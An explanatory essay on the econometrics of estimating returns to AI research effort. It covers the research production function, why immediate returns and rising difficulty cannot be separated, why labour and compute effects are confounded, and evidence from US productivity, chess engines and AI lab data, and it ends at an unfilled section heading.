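# Estimating the total return to AI research when the separate effects of labour and compute cannot be identified

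## The equation behind forecasts of AI research progress

Companies that build AI systems have begun to use them for parts of their own research. If AI systems did all of that research on a fixed stock of chips, progress might speed up, because each improvement in AI would also improve the research workforce. Progress might instead slow down, because the easy improvements come first and each later one takes more work. Economists and forecasters study which is more likely using an equation from economic growth theory that links research effort to the pace of progress. The answer depends largely on one ratio in that equation, the long-run percentage gain in software efficiency from a one per cent increase in research effort.

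### Software efficiency and research effort

Software efficiency, written A, measures how little compute (computer processing) it takes to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If a new training method halves the compute needed, A doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut training time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 for a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On that measure, A doubled about every nine months. Buying more chips also makes AI more capable, but it does not change A.

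Research effort, R, is a single index of all the inputs that produce such gains. It combines researchers (L), compute for experiments (E), and compute for running AI systems that themselves do research (K). The experiments are mostly trial training runs that show whether an idea works. K was probably small until coding agents arrived, but it is now growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on what any lab spends on K.

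Combining people and machines into a single index assumes that a unit of effort from an AI system faces the same rising difficulty as a unit of effort from a person. Cunningham and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, because it lets them use the record of human research to calibrate a forecast about automated research. Anyone who rejects it needs another reason to think the human record is relevant to that forecast.

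### The research production function

The equation that links effort to progress is

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) R^λ

The left side is the proportional growth rate of software efficiency, A, per year. A rate of 0.7 means that A doubles about once a year. On the right, θ (theta) is a constant that sets the scale and depends on the units chosen. R^λ represents how current effort raises growth, and A^(−β) represents how past progress slows it.

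Because the formula is made of powers, its two exponents are elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. The exponent λ (lambda), the immediate returns, is the percentage rise in the current rate of progress from one per cent more effort. If λ were 1, doubling effort would double the rate of progress. There are reasons to expect a λ below 1, since researchers duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of research in general that found fairly strong diminishing returns of this kind, which economists call "stepping on toes". The other exponent, β (beta), measures rising difficulty. It is the percentage fall in the rate of progress, at fixed effort, for each one per cent increase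 in software efficiency.

For example, suppose A and R are both 1 today, θ is 0.7 a year, and λ and β are both 0.5. At this initial rate, A doubles in about a year. If the lab quadruples its effort and keeps it there, the growth rate at first doubles to 1.4, because the square root of four is two, and A doubles in about six months at that rate. Once software efficiency, A, has risen fourfold, the drag term has fallen to a half and the growth rate is back at 0.7, even though effort is still four times its original level.

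If β were 0.25, the boost would last until A had risen sixteenfold. If β were 1, it would be gone after a single doubling. What separates these cases is the ratio

r = λ/β

which is 1 in the first case, 2 in the second and one half in the third. This is the total return. Solving the equation for A at some fixed growth rate g gives A = (θ/g)^(1/β) R^(λ/β), so one per cent more effort sustains the same pace at a level of A that is r per cent higher. The literature mostly calls r the "returns to research effort".

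### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

In the simplest picture of full automation, AI researchers run on a fixed stock of chips, c. Doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much research work, so effort is proportional to software efficiency. Three lines then settle the matter:

R = cA

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) (cA)^λ = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as A rises if λ > β, that is, if r > 1, and falls if r < 1.

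*Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a paper from Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, sets out this case and borrows the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's names for the two outcomes, "foom" and "fizzle". If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, then r = 1.25 and each doubling of A takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the infinite series of doublings is over in about fifteen years. No physical process can double infinitely many times, so the sensible reading is that progress accelerates until something outside the equation stops it. If β is 0.6 instead, r is about 0.83 and each doubling takes 7 per cent longer than the last. Progress never ends, but the tenth doubling takes nearly two years. At exactly r = 1, growth stays exponential. The ratio r determines only whether progress accelerates or slows, and the gap λ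 − β determines how fast that change builds.

The derivation is short because the simple case makes strong assumptions. Epoch AI points out that two of them bias the result in opposite directions. The model holds the chip stock fixed, which understates the case for an acceleration because companies keep buying chips. It also treats thinking as the only input, although software research needs experiments too. Better software may not greatly reduce the compute those experiments need, and if it doesn't, the model overstates that case.

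The equation R = cA also assumes that A measures the efficiency of *running* AI systems, because that efficiency determines how many AI researchers the available chips can run. Much of the available data is about the efficiency of training them. The two may well improve together, but where they don't, the threshold for an r estimated from training data is not exactly 1.

The same line also assumes that effort rises one for one with A. Cunningham and colleagues relax this by letting better software raise AI capability, which in turn raises research effort. Progress then feeds itself if r multiplied by the elasticities of both links exceeds 1. In the simple case, the two elasticities multiply to exactly 1. If they multiplied to one half, r would have to be above 2. Cunningham and colleagues also doubt that the exponents stay constant. Software that already runs at 50 per cent of its possible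 efficiency can at most double its efficiency, so AI research could grow quickly for a while on the parts that AI is good at and then stall on the rest.

The threshold for explosive growth changes again if research effort depends on the wider economy. In a model by Erdil and colleagues, A is the productivity of a whole economy and research effort is its capital stock, which grows as part of output is invested. If output rises with capital to the power α, growth is steadily exponential when r + α = 1 and explosive when r + α is greater than 1. With α at one third, the threshold for r is two thirds. Here too, λ and β matter only through their ratio, r, which is why so much of the literature reports r and treats the separate exponents as secondary.

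### Where the equation comes from

Paul Romer's 1990 growth model is the special case with β = 0 and λ = 1. Growth in that model is proportional to the number of researchers, so a country that doubled its researchers would permanently double its growth rate. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified version in which long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth. Economists call such models semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but steady growth continues only as long as research effort keeps growing.

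The best-known evidence for rising difficulty came later, in Bloom, Jones and colleagues' *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017 working paper; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, a ratio that is constant in Romer's model. They found that in the United States since the 1930s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 while research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

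Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell within single technologies. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5 per cent a year, and it declined at more than 85 per cent of the firms in their sample. Defenders of constant research productivity argue that the extra researchers in the national figures may have spread out over more products, leaving the effort per product and its yield unchanged. The declines within single technologies are hard to reconcile with that explanation, at least for the technologies they could measure.

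Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy applied the model to AI. Davidson defined "effective compute" as software multiplied by physical compute, so that a better algorithm counts as extra chips, and used semi-endogenous equations to calculate software and hardware progress from research spending. His simulations gave a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. Erdil and colleagues later fitted the equation directly to several kinds of software, with a chess engine as their best-documented case. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extended the equation to a network of research sectors that speed each other up. In their simulation, full automation of software research plus 5 per cent automation elsewhere leads to a singularity,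 meaning growth without limit, within six years.

All of these forecasts need values for the exponents, and the values have to come from somewhere.

### Identification and the two separation problems

If two people who pack boxes in a warehouse always work the same shifts, the manager's records show only their joint output, say 30 boxes an hour. One might pack 20 and the other 10, or each might pack 15, and the manager couldn't tell which even from a hundred years of such records. Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind available would fix its value, so the joint output here is identified but the separate outputs are not.

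Now suppose that one of the two was off sick for a single afternoon. In principle, the records can now separate their outputs, but that afternoon may have been unusually busy or slow, so many different splits fit the records almost equally well. The separate outputs are then weakly identified. The joint figure is enough if the manager plans to schedule the same pair next month, but not if the manager plans to hire three more people like the first and none like the second.

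The research production function has three unknown parameters, θ, β and λ. Erdil and colleagues note that identifying them takes at least three periods of data on progress and effort, or at least four if the equation allows for random noise. The periods must also differ in ways that separate the effects of the three parameters, and in research they rarely do.

This creates two problems. The first is separating λ from β. The chip industry grew at a roughly constant rate while its research effort rose eighteenfold. If λ was 1, rising difficulty must have cut the rate of progress by a factor of 18 over those decades; if λ was 0.5, it must have cut it by a factor of about 4.2. Both cases give the same growth rate and the same ratio of λ to β, so steady growth in effort and output can identify r but not λ and β separately.

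The other problem is separating the effect of labour from that of compute. Leaving AI researchers aside, the effort term R^λ becomes L^a E^b, where the labour exponent a and the compute exponent b add up to λ. These exponents are hard to estimate separately because AI companies have hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect put staff growth at the leading labs at two- to threefold a year and growth in the world's stock of AI chips at about 3.3-fold. If research were automated on a fixed stock of chips, the supply of AI labour would grow with A while the compute for experiments stayed constant. Forecasting progress in that case requires an estimate of a as well as λ.

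## Why immediate returns and rising difficulty cannot be told apart

Taking logarithms of both sides turns the research production function into a sum:

log((1/A)(dA/dt)) = log θ − β log A + λ log R

In this form it is a linear regression, which estimates how much each of several variables contributes to an outcome. The outcome is the log of the growth rate, and the explanatory variables, or regressors, are log A and log R, with coefficients −β and λ. Real data come in intervals such as years, so Erdil and colleagues put the average growth rate over each interval on the left, and the value of A at its start and the average effort during it on the right. This approximation is good when the intervals are short enough that effort hardly changes within one.

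A regression separates the effects of two causes by comparing periods that differ in one but not the other. To estimate λ, a researcher would like periods with similar software efficiency but very different effort. A field that grows steadily has no such periods. Suppose that software efficiency, A, doubles every year while effort, R, quadruples, and that both start at 1. Then log R is exactly twice log A in every year, so the value of one regressor determines the value of the other.

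Since the growth rate in this example is constant, extra effort must raise it each year by the same factor that rising difficulty lowers it. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, effort doubles the growth rate and difficulty halves it. With λ = 0.25 and β = 0.5, effort multiplies it by about 1.41 and difficulty divides it by the same number. With λ = 2 and β = 4, effort multiplies it by 16 and difficulty divides it by 16. All three pairs fit the record perfectly, but they predict different results if a lab suddenly doubles its effort. Its rate of progress would at first rise by 41 per cent under the first pair, 19 per cent under the second and 300 per cent under the third.

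In general, if software efficiency grows at the rate g_A and effort at the rate g_R, the two effects cancel when

λ g_R = β g_A

This condition fixes the total return λ/β at g_A/g_R, here one half, but doesn't determine the size of either exponent. It also holds when λ and β are both zero, in which case progress continues at a constant rate regardless of research spending. Steady growth alone therefore can't rule out that research spending has no effect.

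### The ridge in the likelihood

Statisticians often estimate a model's parameters by maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a set of parameter values is the probability of the observed data if the model had those values, and the estimate is the set of values with the highest likelihood.

The likelihood can be pictured as the height of the ground on a map, with λ running east and β running north. If the data identify both exponents well, the ground is a round hill with a clear summit. If A and R have both grown exponentially, it is a long, straight ridge that starts at the origin. The fit is equally good all along the crest and worsens quickly to either side. Every point on the crest has the same ratio of λ to β, so the direction of the ridge gives r.

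Real data series fluctuate, so one point on the ridge fits slightly better than the others, and a computer will report it as the best estimate. That point may fit only trivially better than one with exponents twice as large.

### How many observations it takes

Erdil and colleagues derive their minimum of three periods of data, or four with noise, by solving the equation. Moving the terms in A to one side and integrating from time t₁ to time t₂ gives

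(A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β) / β = θ ∫ R^λ dt

Each pair of successive values of A therefore gives one equation in the three unknowns, so solving for them requires three periods, which means four observed values of A and the path of effort between them. The size of the noise is a fourth unknown, which requires a fifth value of A, and noise with a more complicated pattern requires more.

This count assumes that each period contributes a different equation. On an exponential path, every period gives the same equation, so a century of yearly data yields only two conditions for the three unknowns, one for θ and one for the ratio λ/β. Real records fall between this extreme and a clean experiment, and the correlation between the regressors roughly indicates how close they are to each.

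Call that correlation ρ. It is 0 if log A and log R move independently and 1 if they lie on a single rising line. Rescale both regressors so that each has an average of zero and a variance of one, and let n be the number of observations and v the variance of the noise. In ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a regression, the variances of the two estimated coefficients are the diagonal entries of v/n times the inverse of the regressors' correlation matrix. That inverse is

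1/(1 − ρ²) × [ 1, −ρ ; −ρ, 1 ]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Each exponent therefore has a variance of

v / (n(1 − ρ²))

With uncorrelated regressors, the variance of each estimated exponent would be v/n. Correlation reduces the precision of each estimate as much as shrinking the sample from n to n(1 − ρ²) would. The factor 1 − ρ² is the share of the variance in log R that the best linear prediction from log A leaves unexplained, and only this unexplained variation helps to separate the exponents. A correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to losing a quarter of the sample. At 0.9, a hundred observations give the same precision as 19 with uncorrelated regressors, and at 0.99 the same as about two.

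The off-diagonal entries explain why the ratio can still be estimated. They are negative, and β enters the regression with a minus sign, so the errors in β and λ are positively correlated. A sample that gives too high a λ will usually give too high a β as well, and much of the error cancels when one is divided by the other. In the rescaled units, the spread of the estimates along the ridge is √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) times the spread across it.

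### The case of US productivity

Erdil and colleagues applied this reasoning to the national data behind Bloom and colleagues' claim that ideas are getting harder to find. Here A is total factor productivity, the economy's output per unit of labour and capital combined. To measure research input, Bloom and colleagues started with national investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, music, books and films. They divided this by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to get the number of highly educated workers the spending could have hired.

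These data give 67 annual values, from 1948 to 2014. The correlation between the input and output series is about 0.974, which makes the ridge nearly nine times as long as it is wide. Since 1 − ρ² is about 0.051, the 67 observations give only about as much precision as three uncorrelated ones. At the same correlation, matching the precision of 67 uncorrelated years would take about 1,300 years of data.

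The plain regression can't be run on this record because US productivity sometimes fell, as it did between 1976 and 1983, and a negative growth rate has no logarithm. Erdil and colleagues instead used a version of the equation in which random fluctuations can lower productivity, and fitted it by maximum likelihood. To get standard errors, which measure how far an estimate would typically stray by chance, they refitted the model to 100 artificial versions of the data (a bootstrap) and measured how much the estimates varied.

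| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Rising difficulty, β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| Immediate returns, λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| Total return, r, with no restriction on λ | 0.245 | unbounded |
| Total return, r, with λ required to be positive | 0.251 | 0.056 |

The standard error of λ is more than 60 per cent of the estimate, and that of β is nearly half. Going two standard errors either way, λ could be anything from about −0.3 to 3. The total return, once λ has to be positive, has a standard error of only 22 per cent of the estimate, and the same rough range for it is 0.14 to 0.36. The distribution has a longer tail towards low values, so the lower end of that range is a little optimistic. (Without the restriction, the standard error of r is unbounded because r is a ratio of two uncertain numbers.)

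Bloom and colleagues avoided the problem by setting λ to 1. In slides presenting their paper, they gave the lack of consensus on the right value of λ as one reason. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, point out that the finding of falling research productivity rests on this sort of assumption, under which growth is proportional to the number of researchers. With λ at 1, Bloom and colleagues' published estimate of β for the whole economy was about 3.1, far below the 5.42 in the table. The implied total returns are much closer, at 0.32 and 0.25. The two estimates use different methods and start in different decades, but they lie near the same ridge, at quite different points along it.

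### If effort had no effect

The results in that table depend heavily on restricting λ to positive values. Erdil and colleagues tested whether the data rule out λ = 0, the case in which the research input has no effect on productivity, and found that they do not. They compared the model's fit with λ free to its fit with λ set to zero. This gave a p-value of about 0.13, meaning that an improvement in fit at least this large would occur about 13 per cent of the time even if the input had no effect. In the bootstrap, 6 of the 100 runs produced a negative λ, which would mean that more research slows progress, and they read this as a p-value of about 0.06. Both p-values miss the conventional 5 per cent threshold, and they are closer than they look because the comparison of fits counts departures from zero in either direction, while the bootstrap figure counts only one.

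A small standard error on r is therefore no evidence that r describes a causal effect. Any input series that grew by 5.15 per cent a year would have given the same ratio of growth rates, about 0.27, whether or not it drove productivity. If the measured input does drive productivity, one per cent more of it raises productivity by about a quarter of a per cent in the long run, give or take a fifth of that figure.

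There is a further difficulty even for someone who is sure that λ is positive. The total return is independent of λ only when growth is steady, and US productivity growth has slowed. Suppose that the growth rate itself shrinks by a fraction s each year. The boost from effort then no longer fully cancels the drag, so that β g_A exceeds λ g_R by s, and the total return becomes

r = λ g_A / (λ g_R + s)

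If s is zero, λ drops out and r is g_A/g_R as before. If s is positive, the ridge no longer passes through the origin, and r depends on where along the ridge the true values lie. A small λ then goes with a small r, because rising difficulty must offset the growth in effort and also produce the slowdown.

Jones (2002) had run into this two decades earlier, in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*. He compared US productivity between 1950 and 1993 with the number of researchers in five rich countries. The long-run trends alone gave a total return of 0.32 with a standard error of 0.019, which looks very precise. When he estimated λ from the year-to-year data, it came out at 4.5 with a standard error of 2.43. Jones thought this implausibly large and blamed the business cycle, since a boom raises measured productivity and also makes it easier for firms to pay for research. So he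 imposed values of λ that he considered reasonable:

| λ imposed by Jones | Total return, r | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.178 | 0.046 |
| 0.5 | 0.123 | 0.044 |
| 0.25 | 0.076 | 0.033 |

With Jones's reported growth rates of 1.46 per cent for productivity and 4.83 per cent for researchers, and with s at 3.4 per cent a year, the formula above gives 0.18, 0.13 and 0.08, which are close to these results. The choice of λ, which his data could not determine, changes r by more than a factor of two. Jones concluded that uncertainty about the right specification was greater than the sampling error in any one estimate, and he used a range for r of 0.05 to 0.33.

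Some records separate the exponents. Erdil and colleagues fitted a close relative of the same model to Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, and measured effort by the number of tests run per day on the project's testing platform. They had 255 observations of software efficiency, and the correlation between effort and efficiency was much weaker than in the US data. They estimated β at 0.476 with a standard error of 0.066 and λ at 0.392 with a standard error of 0.079, and they rejected λ = 0 with a p-value of about 0.004. They were still cautious, because developers may run more tests when the engine seems to be improving fast, so that effort partly follows progress. They found no good way to correct for this.

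### The dispute over the research input

An estimate of λ that might be zero can also mean that the input series measures the wrong thing. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues had already made this criticism of Bloom and colleagues in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2021). Their main example was computer chips, where Bloom and colleagues' headline finding is that the number of researchers needed to double chip density rose 18-fold. When Bloom and colleagues counted only semiconductor research, the rise was 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues then supposed that half of this research went into other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells and sensors, which would reduce the rise to 4-fold. If the most gifted engineers had also moved into software, so that the average chip researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, effective effort would not have risen at all.

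They presented this as a hypothetical exercise and said they found it implausible that the number of researchers needed had stayed constant. They wanted to show that a few debatable assumptions could remove the whole effect. If effort had been flat while chips improved at a constant rate, there would be no rising difficulty to explain, and β would be zero.

Bloom and colleagues do adjust for talent. They divide spending by wages, so a less able researcher who earns less also counts for less. Guzey and colleagues object that pay varies far less than ability. They cite Steve Wozniak, later a co-founder of Apple, whose salary as a Hewlett-Packard engineer in 1976 was only 1.22 times the average for men with a degree. One engineer is weak evidence about a whole industry, but the adjustment does depend on wages tracking research output, and Guzey and colleagues say that Bloom and colleagues never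 demonstrated this.

In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues asked whether anyone really believes that the same number of researchers, at constant quality, worked on chip density in 1975 and in 2005. This is a strong answer to the suggestion that effort did not rise, but it doesn't address the failure to reject λ = 0, which concerns whether the rise in the measured input affected productivity. Erdil and colleagues think this failure strengthens the criticism, since a series that fitted the data well would have been some evidence that Bloom and colleagues had chosen the right one.

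The series may also omit research capital, such as equipment. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, added a measure of this capital to US data for 1968 to 2019, with patent applications as the output. They found that it is an essential input that complements researchers and only imperfectly replaces them. An index based on researchers alone would then track true effort badly whenever researchers and capital grew at different rates.

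The best argument for a positive λ comes from outside these data. If λ were zero for research effort properly measured, every researcher in the country could halve their hours and progress would continue at the same rate. Hardly anyone believes that. The failure to reject zero is also poor evidence that effort doesn't matter, because if λ were truly 1 and its standard error 0.82, a test at the 5 per cent level would reject zero only about one time in four. Jones relied on this kind of outside judgement when he confined λ to between 0.25 and 1. Erdil and colleagues accept that a reader may have good reasons for doing the same, but object that Bloom and colleagues' data add almost nothing to those reasons. The reasons also apply to research effort itself, and a separate argument is needed to show that intellectual property spending divided by graduate wages is a good measure of it.

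## Why past data do not separate researchers from compute

Forecasting automated research on a fixed stock of chips takes a value for the labour exponent a on its own. Splitting effort between researchers, L, and experimental compute, E, gives

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) L^a E^b

Suppose that L and E both start at 1 and grow at the same rate g. Then L^a E^b equals e^((a+b)gt), in which a and b appear only as a sum. If progress is also steady, at the rate g_A, the condition λ g_R = β g_A becomes

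(a + b) g = β g_A

The past data therefore show that the total return, (a + b)/β, equals g_A/g. Any division of a + b between researchers and compute fits the data equally well.

### One history and three futures

If a lab's staff, experimental compute and software efficiency have all tripled every year, its total return is 1. When β is 0.5, a and b must add up to 0.5, and every row of the table below fits the lab's history exactly. Now suppose the lab's compute stops growing while its staff keeps tripling.

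| Labour exponent, a | Compute exponent, b | Rise in A over the next five years | Eventual yearly rise in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 121-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 48-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 22-fold | 1.2-fold |

Had compute kept tripling, A would have risen 243-fold in all three cases.

The split between labour and compute can also determine whether automated research speeds up. If research is fully automated but the stock of chips is fixed, only L grows with A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(a−β). Progress then accelerates only if a/β is above 1. With a total return of 1.5, progress accelerates if labour accounts for four fifths of the return (a/β = 1.2) but slows if labour accounts for half (a/β = 0.75).

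Different but constant growth rates for the two inputs don't help much. The condition becomes a g_L + b g_E = β g_A, which is still one equation for two unknown ratios, a/β and b/β. Their sum, the total return, now also depends on how it is split between staff and compute. When A triples each year while staff doubles and compute grows 3.3-fold, the total return is 1.58 if only staff matters and 0.92 if only compute does.

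### The staff and chip series

The real data look much like these examples. Cunningham and colleagues cite two- to threefold yearly growth in lab staff, but only for 2023 to 2025. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found the same range for OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. The world's stock of AI chips has grown slightly faster, at about 3.3-fold a year.

The gap between compute growth and staff growth may be closing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will fall towards 2.5-fold a year, which is in the middle of the range for staff growth.

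Comparing labs, like comparing years, does not separate the effect of researchers from that of compute, because Anthropic has increased both its staff and its compute spending faster than OpenAI. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts staff growth at 2.4-fold a year for Anthropic and twofold for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

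Suppose someone has six yearly figures for one lab, and the correlation between log L and log E is 0.98. By the formula for correlated regressors, the effective sample is 6 × (1 − 0.98²), or about a quarter of one observation. The standard error of each exponent is about five times what it would be if the inputs had varied independently. Even this is optimistic, because the regression must also estimate θ and β from the same six points, and log A follows much the same trend.

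A correlation of 0.98 is not extreme for series like these. If compute grew perfectly steadily and staff grew 2.5-fold a year on average, headcount would have to stray from its trend by around 30 per cent in a typical year to bring the correlation down that far. Errors in the data could be as large as that, in which case much of the apparently independent movement would be noise:

- **Staff.** Using Epoch AI's headcounts, *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gets growth of 1.7-fold a year for OpenAI and threefold for Anthropic, against its main estimates of 2 and 2.4. The notes to Epoch AI's *AI companies*, a database built largely from company statements and press reports, warn that the counts are not fully comparable. OpenAI's total includes many support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI employees. None of these totals is a count of researchers.
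- **Compute.** The world's chip stock is only a stand-in for E, since most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier labs, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains. Estimates for individual labs are rough. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five labs, and its range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100 chips to 2.5 million.
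- **Length.** The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other chip designers.

One input has recently stopped growing in step with the others. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at OpenAI's prices for model access, has been doubling roughly every month. This variation is useful, but it is in K, the compute that runs AI researchers, so it adds a third exponent to estimate.

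### When success brings in money

Staff and compute grow together partly because the same money pays for both. The Information reported that within one year Anthropic's staff had grown from 85 to 300 and OpenAI's from 375 to 770, which it found unsurprising given how much the companies had raised. Labs can raise more when their research is going well, so progress leads to growth in staff and compute as well as resulting from it. This biases a regression of progress on these inputs, and more years of data do not remove the bias.

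*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) traces this problem to a 1944 paper by Jacob Marschak and William Andrews on estimating production functions, the equations that link a firm's inputs to its output. Managers can see changes in productivity that the statistician can't, and they adjust their inputs in response.

Suppose the true exponents are a = 0.3 for labour and b = 0.2 for compute, and a lucky discovery raises a lab's rate of progress by 20 per cent this year. The lab responds by renting 10 per cent more compute, but hiring takes longer, so its staff stays on trend. The extra compute adds about 2 per cent to progress, for a total increase of about 22 per cent. A regression based on episodes like this would attribute the whole increase to compute and put b at about 2.1, ten times its true value. More such episodes would make the estimate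 more precise but would not remove the bias. If the lab could hire faster than it could get chips, the regression would overestimate a instead.

Economists have developed corrections for this bias in data on ordinary firms, but these generally require data on many firms, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. The corrections also generally require assumptions about when managers choose each input.

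A lab that spends its budget perfectly causes a different difficulty. Let w be the cost of a researcher and p the cost of a unit of compute. The lab gets the most effort for its money when

pE / wL = b/a

so its mix of inputs changes only when their relative price changes. A long record would then contain little variation in the mix if prices moved smoothly. But the same equation offers a shortcut, because the split of spending gives the ratio of the exponents without any regression.

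### A fit to five decades of computing data

Douglas and Verstyuk use this shortcut. They model AI research output as

Y = Z E^α L^(1−α)

where E is the stock of US computing power, L is the number of US computer scientists and systems analysts, and Z is a general productivity term. They compare the model with six measures of output: AI papers, AI patents, chess-engine ratings, a language benchmark, an image-recognition benchmark, and their own index built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets.

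They set α, the compute exponent, at 0.2 instead of estimating it from these series. They chose this value because pay took about 80 per cent of value added in the US scientific research and development industry in 2017, which gives a labour exponent of 0.8. They fit only a constant for each measure. The model then explains 66 to 93 per cent of the variation in the six series, which have 9 to 26 observations each.

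This is a real test, because a model with one free constant can easily get the slope wrong. Papers and patents have doubled about every ten years while computing power has doubled about every two, so a model in which output rose in proportion to compute would fail badly. But the test can't distinguish an exponent of 0.2 from nearby values. Computing power that doubles every two years adds about 7 per cent a year to output if the exponent is 0.2, and 3.5 per cent if it is 0.1. If Z also grew by 3.5 per cent a year, the lower exponent would fit about as well. Douglas and Verstyuk hold the average of Z constant when they fit the model, but acknowledge that it might be growing exponentially.

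The compute series is also uncertain. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing power has risen, and point out that Nvidia's revenue rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. Faster growth in AI compute would improve the model's fit to the combined index and most of the other measures, but not to papers. The index has doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers, so the same exponent can't easily match both unless something else differs between them.

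The payroll share is weak evidence about frontier labs because it comes from a much broader industry. Douglas and Verstyuk also call 0.2 a possible upper bound, since their method attributes everything other than pay to computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training AI models. Applying the same shortcut to that figure would make the labour exponent about a third of the total instead of four fifths. Better figures are hard to get because Epoch AI's spending breakdown covers three companies and can't separate out Anthropic's staffing costs.

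Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that more researchers translate almost fully into more research output. That conclusion depends on the 2017 payroll figure and the assumption that the exponents add up to 1. Their model also has no term for rising difficulty. So 0.8 and 0.2 are at most estimates of the ratio of a to b, not of the size of either exponent.

### Substitution between researchers and compute

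The form L^a E^b assumes that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. A more general function lets it take other values:

R = [s E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − s) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here L, E and R all equal 1 today, and s is the share of spending that goes to compute. As σ approaches 1, this becomes the power function E^s L^(1−s).

The value of σ matters a great deal if one input grows much faster than the other. Suppose a lab spends equally on staff and compute, and AI then multiplies its research labour by 100 while its compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

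Spending data show how a lab responds as compute becomes more plentiful, but Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that such data can't determine σ if technical change may favour one input over the other, unless the analyst restricts the path of that change. Suppose that compute per researcher rises fourfold and spending on compute doubles relative to spending on staff. One explanation is that σ is 2 and technology has favoured neither input. Another is that σ is 0.5 and better tools have made researchers eight times as productive relative to chips, so compute has become the scarce input even though there is more of it. Both explanations match the figures exactly, but in the example above the first predicts a 30-fold rise and the second predicts less than a doubling.

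Growiec and colleagues' work on US research shows how much the restriction matters. They estimated σ between research labour and research capital, such as equipment, under several assumptions about how the productivity of each input changed over time:

| Assumed productivity of research labour | Assumed productivity of research capital | Estimate of σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | No change | 0.84 | 0.17 |
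| Growth may speed up or slow down | No change | 2.53 | 0.92 |
| Constant growth | Constant growth | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Growth may speed up or slow down | Growth may speed up or slow down | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Constant growth | Long wave around a trend | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Growiec and colleagues prefer the last version, which fits the data far better than the others, and a variant of it that gives 0.76. Most of their estimates also stay below 1 when they replace patent applications with other measures of research output. This is decent evidence that capital and researchers complement each other in US research as a whole. However, the standard error of 0.02 leaves out the uncertainty about whether the productivity of capital followed the assumed wave.

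The version that estimates σ at 0.99 has another problem, because the data can hardly distinguish a rise in one input's productivity from a rise in the other's when σ is close to 1. In that version, Growiec and colleagues estimate that the productivity of research labour fell by 1.3 per cent a year, with a standard error of 31 percentage points.

Even if we assume there is no biased technical change, σ is hard to estimate from the shape of the relationship between inputs and output, because functions with different values of σ nearly coincide close to the observed mix of inputs. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year and compute 3.3-fold, compute per researcher rises only about fourfold in five years. If the functions are set equal in the middle of that period, with equal spending on the two inputs, the function with σ = 0.5 gives about 6 per cent less effort at either end than the power function.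 If immediate returns, λ, are 0.5, the rate of progress differs by only 3 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress across the whole training process that run from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year, so we could not detect a difference that small in any existing series.

### Does research capital explain falling research productivity?

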